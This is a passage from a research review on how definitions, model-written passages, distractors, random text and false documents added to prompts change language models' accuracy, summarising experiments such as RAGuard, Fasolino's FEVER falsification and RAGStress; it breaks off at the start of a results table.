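Some of the answer keys are doubtful, which limits how far these figures can be trusted. Two models checked the keys, and for the exchange documentation they both supported only 5 of 20. One of the researchers then reviewed 27 questions from the four collections by hand, mostly ones on which the models had disagreed. Ten had valid keys, 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source, and 3 were borderline. One question offered only the letters A to D as its options, and another treated something the contract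 merely permits as compulsory. Because the researcher picked out doubtful cases, 14 in 27 is not an estimate of the overall defect rate. But even a defect rate of a few percent could explain a fair number of the 83 breaks. Defects are unlikely to explain the gap between the source and self-written definitions on the invented vocabulary, since both results come from the same questions and keys.

### Medical terms, and definitions that belong to something else

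Two years earlier, Munnangi and colleagues had compared sources of definitions in tests where models listed the medical entities in a text and then revised the list. Definitions from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database of medical vocabularies, raised GPT-4's scores by a relative 15% on average. When models were asked to revise one entity at a time without definitions, scores mostly fell slightly.

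The model could work out what to extract from the list of phrases that the lookup program picks out, even without the definitions. Munnangi and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the model received the terms' names without their definitions. They also tried replacing the UMLS definitions with ones from Wikidata, a general-purpose database, and with ones that GPT-4 had written. The scores are F1, out of 100.

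| Text added before the revision | GPT-4, chemicals and diseases | GPT-4, diseases only | Llama 2, biomedical concepts | Llama 2, clinical trial criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first list, no revision | 70.9 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 4.2 |
| names only | 68.1 | 47.3 | 28.9 | 7.5 |
| UMLS definitions | 76.2 | 60.9 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Wikidata definitions | 72.9 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4's definitions | 69.2 | 54.8 | 25.3 | 7.3 |

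In the control, names alone made GPT-4's lists worse, so its gain must come from the definitions. For Llama 2, however, names alone produced about a third of the gain on biomedical concepts and more than half on trial criteria.

GPT-4 gained little from its own definitions, which lowered one of its scores by 1.7 points and raised the other by 0.2. Only these two results test self-written definitions, because Llama 2 used definitions written by GPT-4. Llama 2 gained three points on trial criteria with them, but it gained as much from the names alone, so the definitions may have contributed nothing.

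In another experiment, Munnangi and colleagues made the definitions less and less relevant. They first gave the model definitions of entities from a different text in the same collection, which could include other diseases when the task was to find diseases. Next they left out definitions of entities of the type the model was looking for. They also attached a random wrong definition to each term in the text, so "arrhythmia" might be paired with the definition of another term. Finally, they took definitions from a different kind of document, such as trial criteria instead of research abstracts. Scores declined as relevance fell, but even definitions of other entities of the right type produced consistent gains over no definitions. Perhaps they served as examples of what counts as a disease.

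These results fit Wu and Xiao's, but they can't show how many correct answers the definitions made wrong. F1 combines all the answers into one score, and when Munnangi and colleagues looked at individual cases, they sampled only ones that the definitions had corrected. The models are also old, and the test sets for these experiments had at most 100 texts each.

Other work has also found no clear benefit from giving a model text it wrote itself. *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (2023) describes a system for drafting entries in scientific vocabularies. In one variant, the model wrote a description of a term and then received it as background. GPT-4's definitions rose slightly in rated accuracy (3.95 to 4.10) but fell in consistency (3.66 to 3.07). GPT-4 also got worse at stating how terms relate, while the weaker GPT-3.5 got better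 at it.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Disambiguate Swedish Words?* (2024), GPT-4o wrote definitions of word senses based on related words in a Swedish lexicon. On one standard test, these definitions barely changed how well GPT-4o picked the right sense, although every model in the study had done better with definitions written by lexicographers.

Web search can supply the meaning of a word that is missing from a model's training data, though not always. *KoAGE* (2026) tested three models on 46 Korean words that entered use after the models' training data ended. Search improved their definitions substantially, but for nine of the words no model gave an exact definition. At least one model could define two of those nine after reading a single sentence that used the word.

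### Model-written text against retrieved text

In these experiments, the model saw one definition of a term at a time. A system that both searches for text and has a model generate background can get two texts that disagree. Tan and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, using short passages instead of definitions.

For each question from two standard collections, Tan and colleagues took the top Wikipedia passage that a search engine returned and had a model write a passage of about the same length (roughly 100 words). A model then answered the question from each passage separately. They kept only the questions for which exactly one of the two answers was correct and each answer appeared in its passage. Finally, they gave the model both passages in random order.

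GPT-4 got 91% of the Natural Questions items right when the correct answer came from the model-written passage, but only 18% when it came from the retrieved passage. It had answered all the questions in this second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models did about as badly on such questions, and no model got more than 22% of them right in either collection.

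GPT-4's preference for its own passages is more reasonable than these figures suggest. Its passage was the correct one in 1,120 of its 1,883 conflicts on Natural Questions, so always trusting it would have been right 59% of the time, compared with 41% for always trusting the retrieved passage. GPT-4 was right about 61% of the time. This reasoning doesn't justify the preference in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, which favoured its own passages almost as strongly even though they were right in only 52% of conflicts.

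GPT-3.5 might favour model-written passages because they agree with the answers it would give from memory. To test this, Tan and colleagues picked questions for which its answer without any passage differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still gave the model-written passage's answer 68% of the time, the retrieved passage's 13% and its own earlier answer 1%. Memory may still play a part, because GPT-3.5 wrote those passages and so must have assigned their answers some probability, even where it would first have given another. But GPT-3.5 also favoured passages written by Llama 2, so some of the effect must come from the text itself.

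Word overlap with the question seems to matter. Model-written passages share more words with the question than retrieved passages do (an overlap score of 0.37 compared with 0.18 on TriviaQA), and the preference for model-written passages was generally stronger where this gap was larger. One question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the German defence line known as the Siegfried Line. The retrieved passage explains that the British called it the "Hindenburg Line", a name the other Allies later adopted. The model-written passage opens by repeating the question almost word for word, but it wrongly gives the answer as "Westwall" and dates the line's construction to between 1936 and 1940, well after the war had ended.

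The second feature is completeness. Search systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, whereas a model asked for 100 words writes a passage with a beginning and an end. Tan and colleagues took longer model-written passages and cut them off at the end of a sentence. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always following the model-written passage, the larger Llama 2's preference fell from 0.61 to 0.26 on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.75 to 0.49 there but hardly changed on TriviaQA.

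A later study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), appears to contradict these findings. GPT-3.5 and a large Llama 2 model rewrote human passages, changing the style but not the content. Neither model generally preferred its own version. When the human passage was true and the model's own version contained a false answer, GPT-3.5 relied on the human one about 70% of the time. But when models wrote passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 favoured these over human ones in 86% of cases on one collection and 75% on the other, though Llama 2 did not. Each of these samples held only 100 passages.

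The studies are compatible if a model relies more on passages that fit the question closely, regardless of who wrote them. Rewriting a human passage keeps its fit roughly the same, whereas a passage written for the question fits it closely. A definition the model writes itself would have a similar advantage over a contract's definition, because it is a complete statement about the term in question, while the contract's may be half a sentence that refers to an exhibit.

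It is unclear whether current models share this preference. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models still handle contradictions between texts in a prompt poorly and tend to favour whichever text comes first, but they examined only the order of the texts, not their authorship.

### Why a model's own definition can harden a wrong reading

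A self-written definition contains nothing about the document that the model did not already have. It might therefore seem harmless, yet DeepSeek broke 79 right answers with one. A simple account of how a model handles an ambiguous word shows how this can happen. Suppose the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the possible readings of the word:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reading | question) × p(answer | question, reading)

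In an invented example, a trading desk uses "window" for its list of approved clients. The model is told that the desk can't trade with a firm because the firm "is not in the window", and is asked what has to change. The phrase "in the window" suggests a list, so the model assigns a 60% probability to that reading and 40% to the usual one, a period of time. It answers correctly that someone must add the firm to the list.

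Now suppose the system first asks the model what "window" means on a trading desk. The model hasn't seen the question, so it gives the common meaning, a period during which the desk accepts orders. With this definition in the prompt, the probability of the period reading might rise to 90%, and the model answers that the firm must wait. The definition has replaced several possible readings with one that the model chose before it saw the most useful clue.

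If the model had favoured the wrong reading from the start, its answer would have stayed the same, but the error would have become firmer. In either case, the prompt now presents a guess as a fact about the trading desk. A careful reader would give no weight to a note they knew was their own guess.

Models seem to give extra weight to text that repeats their own mistakes. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) sampled models' answers to arithmetic problems to find each model's most common wrong answer, then presented that number to the model as a suggestion from a user or a tool. They also suggested other wrong numbers about equally far from the right answer. All nine models accepted their own typical error more often than these comparison numbers. Gemma-4-31B accepted its typical error 65% of the time and the comparison numbers 6% of the time. On most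 of these problems, the model was already more likely to give its typical error than the right answer without the suggestion, so the suggestion reinforced an existing tendency. Kawada and Kellis tested suggested answers, not definitions, so applying their results to definitions is an inference.

Wu and Xiao's data partly agree with this account. With no definition, DeepSeek got 36% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for made-up words, so a familiar meaning that doesn't apply is worse than no meaning. The further a self-written definition was from the source definition, the more errors the source definition tended to fix, but the correlation was modest for the invented vocabulary (0.30) and close to zero for Reddit and the exchange documentation (about 0.10 in each). The account would also explain why GPT-4's definitions of medical terms did so little harm.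 Those terms had their standard meanings, so a definition from memory was probably close to the right one.

Text from another model can bring in knowledge that the reading model lacks. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) reports tests in which six small open models answered questions from model-written passages, retrieved passages or both. On all three question collections, every model did better with the model-written passages than with the retrieved ones. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B scored 27.0 with model-written passages and 11.2 with retrieved ones. The questions were about public facts, which a model can learn in training. But a stronger model has no more access than a weak one to the private meaning that a contract gives a word in Exhibit A. Without a definition, GPT-6-astra, the strongest model that Wu and Xiao tested, got 36.5% of its questions about redefined common words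 wrong.

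## Experiments with irrelevant and off-target passages

In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems and found that language models solved substantially fewer of them. *The Power of Noise* (2024) studied retrieval and found that passages related to the question but lacking the answer harmed performance, while random passages did not. Later work made the finding about random passages less certain. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report in *The Illusion of Robustness* that other researchers found filler text and even blank space can lower accuracy.

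Irrelevant and off-target passages don't have to be false, and a careful reader would skip them. They could lower a model's accuracy in at least three ways. A passage that resembles the question can distract the model from the passage with the answer. A correct passage on the general subject can make the model underweight a detail in the question. Any added text, even gibberish, changes some answers.

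### How distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned the first of these into a number. They give a model a question and one passage that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The *distracting effect* of the passage is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

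DE(question, passage) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

The score takes little computation because the model only processes the prompt and doesn't generate an answer. To make sure the passages were irrelevant, the researchers removed any that contained the reference answer or that a separate model classified as implying it.

They found some distractors by search, taking the highest-ranked passage left after this filter. In a variant, they subtracted the vector of the correct answer from the vector of the question, so that the search looked for text close to the question but far from its answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four other kinds:

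- *Related topic*: the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son, for a question about when Lincoln was born.
- *Hypothetical*: an account of what couples did on their fifth anniversary in ancient Rome, for a question about the traditional gift.
- *Negation*: a wrong answer that the passage calls a misconception.
- *Modal*: a wrong answer with a hedge, such as that the Pyramids "may have been built" in a certain way.

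Among the written passages, the hedged ones were the most distracting on average and the related-topic ones the least. To distract a model, a passage apparently needs to contain something that could pass for an answer as well as share the question's topic. Hedged and negated passages contain such text, so they resemble passages that assert a wrong answer outright.

The score predicts how much a distractor lowers accuracy. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven open models questions from Natural Questions together with the passage that answers them, then added one distractor. A weak distractor (a score below 0.2) lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, and a hard one (above 0.8) lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost the least with a hard distractor, falling from 81.1% to 75.2%.

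A passage can also score high because the model ignores the instruction and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues deal with this by using the score only to rank passages for the same question, where memory should affect every passage about equally. But the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 are absolute, so some of the "hard" distractors may not have influenced the model at all. If so, the figures above probably understate the harm done by the rest.

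The seven models ranked passages very similarly, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. That seems true of the ranking but not of the size of the effect. One of their examples is a passage about Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", which says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Falcon-3-3B still named the wrong film when the prompt also included the correct passage.

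### Why better search returns worse distractors

The distracting effect was highest for irrelevant passages near the top of the search results and fell steadily further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the results by relevance, raised the effect among the top five. Amiraz and colleagues explain that an irrelevant passage reaches the top only if the search system mistakes it for a relevant one, and the model that reads it is likely to make the same mistake. A stronger search system returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return are more likely to mislead the model.

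*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with different search systems. For more than 60% of questions, the systems that compare vectors returned at least one hard distractor in the top ten. The paper's conclusion overstates this result by describing these passages as lowering accuracy on more than 60% of the questions. The figure is based on passages that score high when the model reads them alone, and the model may still have answered many of those questions correctly.

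A stronger search engine is still the better choice, because the extra relevant passages it finds help far more than its more convincing distractors hurt. Given five passages in random order, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.0% of questions correctly with the best search system and 51.0% with plain keyword search.

### Position in the prompt

Models tend to use text at the start and end of a prompt better than text in the middle. Cuconasu and colleagues tested whether this applies to distractors too. They put one relevant passage among four weak distractors and moved it through the five positions. Qwen2.5-7B did best when the passage came last, right before the question (82.7%), and worst when it came second (79.0%).

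Hard distractors followed the same pattern. The model failed to abstain 36–44% of the time when a hard distractor was at either end of the list, compared with 28–34% when it was in the middle. When a relevant passage was also present, a hard distractor in the middle lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and one in the last position lowered it by about 7.

Putting the best passages in the favoured positions didn't help with real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues tried four orderings based on search rank or on the position effects they had measured, and none was significantly better than shuffling the passages. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5% whatever the order. Their explanation is that relevant passages and hard distractors both rank near the top, so an ordering that favours one also favours the other. There was also little to gain, because even in the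 controlled test, position changed Qwen's accuracy by less than four points.

### Most of the loss comes from the first distractors

Those experiments used five or ten passages. Systems that do research over many steps can collect hundreds. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) tested how accuracy changes as distractors take up more of a long prompt. They kept the prompt's length fixed and always included the passage with the answer. The rest was filler and hard distractors. The filler was either one repeated line ("The grass is green. The sky is blue...") or random Wikipedia passages. The hard distractors came from a keyword search for the question, and a model checked that none contained the answer.

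The table gives accuracy at 128,000 tokens with the repeated line as filler. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts.

| Share of hard distractors | Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 96.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| 1% | 85.5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| 5% | 76.0 | 89.5 | 51.0 | 42.5 |
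| 10% | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| 20% | 70.5 | 82.5 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| 40% | 66.0 | 82.0 | 46.5 | 41.0 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 32.5 |

Each figure rests on 200 questions, so differences of a few points between neighbouring rows mean little. The overall shape is clear, though. Gao and colleagues summarise it with a *drop ratio*:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

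If every distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. For Llama-3.1-8B, it is 0.58 on Natural Questions, 0.68 on TriviaQA and about 1 on HotpotQA, where the first tenth of the distractors accounts for the entire loss. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, it is 0.63. The paper's text gives 0.58 for Qwen, but its tables give that value for Llama.

Gao and colleagues explain the curve by *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weights the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on a distractor is lost to something else. If hard distractors make up a share p of the added text, the attention on the passage with the answer is roughly

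attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the total pull of the distractors if all of them were filler, b is the pull if all were hard, and c stands for the rest of the prompt. Because the weights depend exponentially on an internal matching score, b is much larger than a. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information in the prompt, Gao and colleagues estimated that one token of a hard distractor counts for about 340 tokens of filler. At a share of 10%, hard distractors would then receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors of either kind, and adding more of them changes little.

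This explains the direction and bend of the curve but not its size. Taken literally, a factor of 340 means that nearly all of the lost attention is lost in the first tenth, but only 58% of Llama's total loss of accuracy on Natural Questions occurred there. Accuracy needn't fall in proportion to attention, so the formula is better read as a reason to expect a curve of this kind than as a prediction of it.

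The paper's emphasis on the share of distractors may also be misplaced. Ten percent of 128,000 tokens is around 100 passages, which is not a small amount. The tables also allow a comparison by amount. Roughly 3,000 to 4,000 tokens of hard distractors fill the shortest prompt that Gao and colleagues tested (4,000 tokens) but only 3% of the longest. With that amount of hard text, Llama-3.1-8B lost between 5 and 9 points on Natural Questions at all six prompt lengths, and between 4 and 7 on TriviaQA. This fits the formula, in which filler hardly counts and the loss depends on the number of hard tokens. In a prompt of 4,000 tokens, Llama lost nothing on Natural Questions until hard distractors made up more than a fifth of the text. A system that retrieves five or ten passages is therefore unlikely to reach the steep part of this curve, except perhaps on questions like those in HotpotQA, where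 a share of 1%, or about ten passages, lowered the score by 10 points.

### Text with no meaning at all

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of text that, unlike a hard distractor, has nothing to do with the question. They made up 10,000 words from random letters, combined them into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each, and put one text before each benchmark question. Eight models answered questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions across many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

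Average accuracy changed by 2.3 points or less in 28 of the 32 pairings of model and benchmark, and GPT-5.5's never changed by more than 0.9. The main exceptions were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained 8.5 on GPQA.

Individual questions changed much more. Each model answered every question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. Let s₀ be the probability of a right answer to question i without added text, and sⱼ the probability with text j. The change for that question, averaged over the M texts, is

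Δᵢ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / M − s₀

*Instability* is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its sign:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the 10% of questions that got worst. If m is the number of questions in that tenth, and Δ₍₁₎ to Δ₍ₘ₎ are their changes, then

worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎) / m

Suppose a model's chance of a right answer rises from 40% to 90% on one question and falls from 90% to 40% on another. Its average accuracy hasn't changed, but its instability is 50%. The rise is a fix and the fall is a break, measured as changes in probability instead of changes in single answers. Each Δᵢ is an average over ten texts, so a question can count as stable even if one text raises the model's chance of answering it correctly and another lowers it. The measure may therefore understate how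 much a particular text matters.

Both measures would be above zero even if the gibberish had no effect. A model that samples its answers will score slightly differently on any two sets of 20 tries. Taking absolute values keeps these random differences from canceling out, and selecting the worst tenth favors the unluckiest draws. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both "conditions" from the answers given without added text, 1,000 times over, and subtracted the average result. On GPQA, this correction reduced GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation from 28.9% to 12.2%.

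| After noise correction | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 11.3% | 53.2% |

The two maxima, Gemini's 13.6% and Mistral's 53.2%, both come from GPQA and call for some caution. Gemini's accuracy on GPQA also rose by 8.5 points, so a good part of its 13.6% is a general improvement. Mistral's worst tenth is just 19 questions, but its result holds up well under a second check. When Zhang and colleagues picked the worst questions using half of the trials and measured the loss on the other half, the loss was 61.7%, with a wide margin of error (40% to 75%).

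The affected questions varied from model to model, which suggests that they weren't simply badly written. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the changes averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Noise can't explain this, because two halves of the *same* model's trials had an average correlation of 0.73. Ambiguous wording didn't predict the changes. A model's uncertainty about a question without the gibberish modestly predicted how much its score would change (a correlation of 0.21), but not in which direction.

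Just ten tokens of gibberish were enough to change some answers, and random web pages also changed some. Earlier questions and answers from the same benchmark caused the most instability. Most of these models answered without reasoning first, and instability is lower when they do reason. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%.

In experiments that add definitions or passages to a question, some of the new errors may come from the mere presence of extra text. Adding irrelevant text of the same length instead would show how many. Repeat runs without any added text, like the ten samples in Wu and Xiao's test, measure only the errors that come from random variation between runs.

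### Correct passages that lower accuracy

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) tests models on a less artificial task, laboratory safety. It contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model has to identify hazards and predict what could go wrong. In one test, the researchers added a standard retrieval system that searched safety material from the US workplace safety agency (OSHA) and the World Health Organization. Most models, including strong commercial ones, did worse with retrieval than without it.

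Zhou and colleagues call this "contextual distraction". They suggest that even correct passages can make a model miss subtle cues in the question. In an invented example, a question describes a small fire in a fume hood where a student was cutting sodium, and asks which extinguisher to use. The search returns an official page with the correct advice that carbon dioxide extinguishers suit fires involving flammable liquids or electrical equipment. The right answer depends on the word "sodium", because burning sodium reacts with carbon dioxide. A model that would have noticed the word without the page may now pick a carbon dioxide extinguisher.

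The result matters because the source material was about as trustworthy as such material gets, so checking the passages for truth would not have prevented the loss in accuracy. The explanation is much less certain. Zhou and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and the drop in accuracy alone fits other explanations equally well. The passages may have acted as ordinary distractors by offering something that looked like an answer, or the extra text may have shifted answers regardless of its content. One test would be to repeat the decisive detail after the passages, in questions that have one. If the passages crowd out that detail, repeating it should restore accuracy, while repeating a detail should help little on questions where no single detail decides the answer.

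The models are also old now, as the commentary *Contextual Distraction* (2026) points out. It suggests having the model answer first, then retrieve passages and reconcile them with its answer, so that retrieval serves as a check. That would keep the passages from influencing how the model first reads the question, but the model might still change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing them.

### Separating similarity from sheer volume

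Gao and colleagues' tables let readers roughly separate two of the effects, because they include results for prompts filled entirely with one kind of text. All the prompts below are 128,000 tokens long and contain the passage with the answer.

| Model and questions | Repeated line | Random Wikipedia passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 82.5 | 62.0 |
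| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 96.0 | 93.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 92.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions | 55.5 | 30.5 | 23.0 |

For Llama-3.1-8B on the three collections of simpler questions, nearly all of the loss came from the passages' similarity to the question. Random passages lowered scores by at most 4.5 points compared with the repeated line, and hard distractors lowered them by another 16 to 21. In the other three rows, most of the loss came from replacing the repeated line with real text of any kind. On HotpotQA, passages that resembled the question were hardly worse than random ones. The older finding that random passages do no harm thus seems to hold for short prompts, and for some models and questions in long ones. In a 4,000-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B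 scored 88.5% with random passages and 89.0% with the repeated line.

Prompt length also affects accuracy. Gao and colleagues shortened prompts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, either by removing only hard distractors or by removing only random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount both ways. The results differed only at the shortest length, 27,000 tokens, where the first method had removed almost every hard distractor.

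Comparisons between models also suggest that similarity and sensitivity to any added text are different effects. Amiraz and colleagues found that models agree closely on which passages are distracting, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no agreement on which questions gibberish disturbs. The first study correlates the chance of abstaining for each passage and the second correlates the change in accuracy for each question, so the contrast is only suggestive. If the contrast holds, a developer could use one model to find passages that are likely to distract another, but would have to test each model separately to learn which of its answers change when the prompt merely gets longer.

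## Experiments with false and slanted documents

Unlike distractors, which lower accuracy without containing a real answer to the question, false and slanted documents contain a wrong one. Researchers either collect such documents from what people have written or create them by altering correct text. Collected documents are more realistic, but altered ones allow a cleaner comparison because everything except the false part stays the same.

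### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected their documents from Reddit. Their dataset, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They dropped intermediate ratings such as "half true", so every claim counts as either true or false. For each claim they searched for posts and kept up to ten, which gave 16,331 documents in all.

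These posts rarely state plain falsehoods. One user asked, "Is it normal to be taxed this much?", and a model took the question as evidence of a tax rise. In another case, a model used a post about a cost of 300 million dollars to support an unrelated claim about 300 billion.

Eight models judged the claims with no context, with posts retrieved from the whole collection, and with only misleading posts. The prompts with posts included a warning that the context might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50.

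| Model | No context | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
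| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Misleading posts lowered average accuracy from 65.0% to 36.5%, a relative drop of about 44%. The paper reports a drop of 46.5%, which leaves out OLMo-1B. Ordinary retrieval also lowered every model's score, by an average of 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five.

The way posts were labelled misleading weakens the evidence from the large drop. Zeng and colleagues showed GPT-4 a claim and a post and asked whether, based on the post, it agreed with the claim. If its answer contradicted PolitiFact's verdict, they labelled the post misleading. Every misleading post had therefore already led one model to a wrong verdict, and it is not very surprising that these posts do the same to other models.

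Zeng and colleagues reply that the labels are not peculiar to GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash relabelled part of the data, and their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's performance also fell less than that of most other models, although the closely related GPT-4 had picked the posts. Zeng and colleagues add that the dataset is meant to collect whatever misleads models, whether or not it misleads people. These are fair replies to the charge that the test is unfair to one model, but the posts would still be selected for making models fail, whichever of the three models labelled them.

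The wording of the labelling question may be a better defence of the result. The question was about what the post supports, so a reader who wasn't misled by a slanted post could still answer correctly that it supports a false claim. To that extent, the test measures whether models follow a post against their own knowledge, and the result is less circular than it first looks.

The baseline is also a problem, because only 788 claims have a misleading post, while the no-context scores seem to cover all 2,648. If the 788 are harder than the rest, models would have got a larger share of them wrong even without the posts.

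Ordinary retrieval had a smaller effect, but this result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the labels. The collection holds only Reddit posts, so the result shows that searching a poor source can be worse than not searching at all, but not what effect searching better sources would have. The difference for o4-mini, which lost less than one point, may be noise.

Four people also judged 64 of the claims, first from memory and then with one post per claim. The two with little political knowledge did better with the posts and the two experts did well both times, whereas the models did worse with the posts. Most of the posts were helpful (36 supporting, 20 misleading and 8 unrelated). This is weak evidence about people in general, because there were only four readers and the paper describes them in one place as members of the research team.

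### A baseline that contained a false passage

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper and shows how much results can depend on the baseline. The experiment gives Llama 3.1 8B factual questions with three retrieved passages, mostly evidence sentences from a fact-checking dataset called FEVER. Simple rules make some of the passages false by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a word such as "never".

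In the earlier version, the number of passages to falsify was

m = max(1, ⌊3p⌋)

where p is the intended share and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This can never be zero. At p = 0 the program still falsified one passage, so the row that Fasolino had published as the clean baseline was corrupted too. There were signs of this in the data. In that row, 14 answers had gone from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Fasolino had put the difference down partly to random variation, but a reviewer found it too lopsided for that and asked for a search for an artefact. In the new version, with a real zero, one answer out of 147 went from right to wrong and none went the other way.

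The rules also failed more often than assumed in the earlier version, because many passages contain nothing to change. When the task was to falsify all three passages, the number rule changed all three in 6% of cases. Fasolino therefore withdrew a ranking of the three rules and sorted the new runs by how many passages had actually changed.

| Passages changed | Runs | Right answers lost | False detail repeated | Model declined to answer |
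|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The third column covers only questions that the model answered correctly with clean passages, and the last two cover all runs. The harm from a single false passage is well supported. The further rise is less certain because the rows contain different mixes of questions. Questions whose passages have no names or numbers tend to be near the top of the table.

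When all three passages were false, the model usually declined to answer, so most of the lost answers don't seem to be repeated falsehoods. But a refusal doesn't show that the model had detected the error, because it also described the context as insufficient in more than half of the answers that repeated a false detail.

Fasolino also added two comparisons that the earlier version lacked. With no context, the model answered 83.7% of questions correctly, compared with 77.6% with clean passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, because its prompt required it to answer only from the context and otherwise to write "Not enough information". When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but it declined to answer when the search had missed the relevant passage.

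The gap between 83.7% and 77.6% calls for more caution because the no-context prompt had to use a different instruction and the 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions. Most of these questions are about famous people and places, so retrieval has little to add.

### A knowledge base with errors in it

The researchers behind *RAGStress* tested several kinds of error on the same questions. They turned 14,042 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark into short reference articles, each of which states the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote twelve faulty versions of every article, with four kinds of fault at three levels of severity:

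- *False answer*: the article names a wrong option as the correct one.
- *Contradiction*: the article keeps the right answer but adds a statement that another option is correct.
- *Number typo*: a figure in the right answer has a missing, extra or swapped digit.
- *Off-topic text*: the article gains two or three irrelevant sentences.

Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions: no retrieval, clean articles, each of the twelve faulty versions, and all versions mixed together. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three levels of severity.

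| Articles available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
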